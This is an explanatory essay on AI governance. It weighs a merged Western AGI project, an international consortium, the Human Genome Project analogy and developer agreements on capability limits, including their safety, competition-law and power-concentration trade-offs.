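Forethought's best guess, though a very uncertain one, is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give too few people too much power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its mistakes, and no commercial need to offer its best systems to anyone else. If those systems were powerful enough, a small group might use them to seize control of the government. Katzke and Futerman add that a project racing in secret would leave elected politicians little time to oversee it.

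Brundage replies that many people can share control of something located in one place, as governments do with CERN. He suggests votes by member countries, public input on how much risk to accept, and some decisions by randomly chosen citizens. Forethought finds such safeguards less reliable than competition, because a company that mistreats its customers loses them to a rival, while the leaders of a project with no rivals can ignore rules they no longer like.

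### Is the Human Genome Project a good model?

Some lessons of the genome race should apply to a parallel public AI project. Governments spent more on sequencing when they feared that a company would control the result, and they are doing the same with AI. Celera used the public data to finish sooner, so AI companies would probably use anything a public laboratory published.

Other features of the genome race have no equivalent in AI. Nobody knows how much work remains before AGI or how to divide it up, and there is no agreed test for whether somebody has built it. Extra teams may therefore help less than they did with the genome. The genome race also had an end, whereas a team that built AGI would have good reason to continue to superintelligence, and its rivals to keep chasing it.

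Each year, Berg and Ho's national AI project would cost more than a thousand times the genome project's original annual budget, without adjusting for inflation. No government could match the spending of today's AI companies without a major political decision.

The most important difference between the genome project and an AGI consortium is that a DNA sequence is fairly safe to give away. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to check its research before sharing it even with member countries, because a method for building safer systems might also make dangerous ones more powerful. Brundage would give the world weaker versions of the consortium's models and decide later whether to release the strongest. By publishing its data, the genome project reduced what its rivals could gain from winning the race. A careful AGI project would struggle to do the same because it couldn't share its work as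 freely.

Finishing early would also be riskier for an AGI project than it was for the genome project. Completing the genome draft a couple of years early was almost entirely good, and laboratories could correct the errors afterwards. An AGI project that saved the same amount of time would leave safety researchers with less time to work, and they might not be able to correct mistakes later.

### Could developers agree on limits instead?

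On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Such an agreement would not require a new laboratory or add a competitor. If every developer complied, a company would gain nothing by reaching a limit without the safeguards to pass it.

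However, slower developers would catch up while the leaders waited. When the leaders met the conditions for the next stage, they would start it with several rivals close behind, which is the most dangerous position in the safety model. The plan would therefore depend on somebody checking the safeguards properly at every stage.

The developers would also need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A limit on computing power, such as MAGIC's, is easier to check, but computing power is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

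Competition law is another obstacle. Brundage wants companies to write joint rules for developing more powerful AI and to test each other's systems, but points out that the law has no exception for safety. The companies would probably need government permission. Officials would have reason to look closely at the rules, since the leading companies could write them to keep newcomers out.

An agreement among a few American companies would not bind Chinese developers, or an American company that refused to sign. Brundage suggests commitments that take effect only when enough others have made them, so that nobody has to go first. A capable developer could still refuse to join. MAGIC could in principle stop such a developer, though only because governments would have agreed to use the force of law against it.

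A public project could help such an agreement work without building AGI itself. It could test models against the agreement's limits, and it would have less reason to cheat than a company judging its competitors. It could also pay for safety research that everyone is free to use. Rendall and colleagues think countries might still cooperate on safety research even if every other plan failed, which would make whoever built AGI first more likely to know how to control it.
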